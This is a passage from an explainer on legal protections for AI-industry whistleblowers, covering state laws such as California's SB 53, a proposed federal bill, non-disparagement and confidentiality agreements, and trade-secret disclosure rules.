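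Other states have followed SB 53 to different degrees. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois passed an act in July 2026 that will require independent safety audits from 1 January 2027. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California, so it probably leaves out many of the same people. New York's AI law relies on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader.

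A federal law could remove many of these differences. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It covers violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety or health. The GPT-4o testers might have met that standard if they had gathered some evidence first.

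The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass any binding AI safeguards stalled in September and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, which restricts sharing the company's private information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

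Under SB 53, frontier developers may not use contracts to prevent covered employees from making the reports the law protects. UK law similarly voids an agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Neither rule gives engineers a general right to publish information they consider important.

A 2016 US federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who is concerned about a lawful deployment may therefore have no clear right to show secret evidence to a regulator. A lawyer can usually hear about the problem in confidence and advise on what the engineer may safely disclose. The engineer should get that advice before copying any documents, because taking files can give the company a separate reason to fire them.
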